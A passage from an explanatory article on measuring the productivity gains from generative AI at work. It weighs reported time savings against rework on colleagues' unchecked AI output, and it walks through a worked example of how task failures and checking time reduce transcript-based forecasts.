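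By a rough estimate, cleaning up after colleagues offsets a noticeable part of the national time saving, but not all of it. At an assumed $50 an hour, the monthly cost of $186 equals about two incidents of two hours each. If 40% of desk workers each lose an extra 20 minutes twice a month, the average loss is 16 minutes a month per desk worker, or about 0.2% of working hours. Counting the full two hours per incident raises the loss to about 1%. The reported US saving is 2.2% across all workers, and presumably higher among desk workers. The estimate covers only bad work that recipients recognised.

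In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI as passing work on to the reader, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the job. One objected to colleagues who send AI-written documents with a note asking the recipient to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Senders of such notes admit they haven't checked the document, but they still record the time saved.

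A company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) comes closer to measuring both time saved and time lost. Employees reported how many hours their AI tool had saved them in the past week, using a negative number if it had slowed them down. They also reported how much time they had lost to colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Subtracting the total time lost from the total time saved would give the company's net saving after known rework, although some of the suspicions would be wrong.

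Even this design misses mistakes that nobody noticed. For example, two accountants might use the same AI tool to draft ten letters each, with a wrong figure in two letters of each batch. One spends two hours checking and correcting the letters, and reports two hours of rework. The other sends all ten unread and reports none. The second accountant's survey answers would make the tool look better. A fall in reported rework could therefore mean that AI had improved or that people had stopped checking.

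In Tech.co's survey, the businesses that spent the most time reworking AI's output were more likely to report large productivity gains. These businesses may use AI more, which would increase both rework time and reported gains, or their careful checking may make AI useful to them.

### Forecasts built from chat transcripts

Transcripts don't depend on people's memory, because they record what the person asked for and what the AI produced. Anthropic's November 2025 study used transcripts to estimate that Claude cut the time for a typical task by about 80%. From such estimates, it projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. When Anthropic accounted for how often Claude completed tasks successfully, in its January 2026 Economic Index, the projection fell to about 1.0 percentage point.

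To estimate savings across the economy, forecasters weight the time saved on each task by the task's share of total wages. If a task accounts for 0.1% of wages and AI cuts its time by 80%, it adds 0.08 percentage points to the estimated saving. The estimate depends heavily on how forecasters treat failures and checking.

Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with AI, so a successful attempt saves 72 minutes. If AI succeeds two times in three, the simplest correction multiplies 72 by two-thirds to get an average saving of 48 minutes, which leaves out the time lost on failed attempts. If the worker spends 18 minutes on each failed attempt and then does the task by hand, the average saving falls to 42 minutes. The worker also has to check every attempt to find out which ones failed. If each check takes 15 minutes, the average saving falls to 27 minutes.

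A worker who never checks saves the full 72 minutes every time, because they hand over the third of the work that is wrong along with the rest. When time is measured only up to the handover, this worker appears to save almost three times as much as the careful worker. If work done by hand contained no errors, 45 of the 72 minutes, or about 63%, would come from less checking.

Correcting a forecast for failures therefore moves it in the right direction, but the correction may be too small. A success rate leaves out time spent checking after the chat, which Anthropic's November study could not count. It can also count work with an unnoticed mistake as a success, as in METR's transcript analysis. The correction can also be too large, because someone may leave a chat with a half-finished draft that a model would score as a failure, then complete it in ten minutes.

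Matching chats to jobs adds further uncertainty. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations. In their own survey, fewer than half of workers within most occupations and tasks use generative AI, so a forecast that applies the saving to everyone who does a task estimates possible future savings rather than current ones.

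National statistics offer a partial check on these estimates. The economist Alex Imas wrote in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised aggregate data were showing signs of gains from AI, after earlier data had not. Output per hour has an advantage over surveys of time saved because it includes the hours a colleague spends repairing a bad report, so it would not rise if rework cancelled the savings. But an undetected error doesn't lower measured output. A consultant's report with a wrong figure adds as much to national income as a correct one, at least until the client acts on it.
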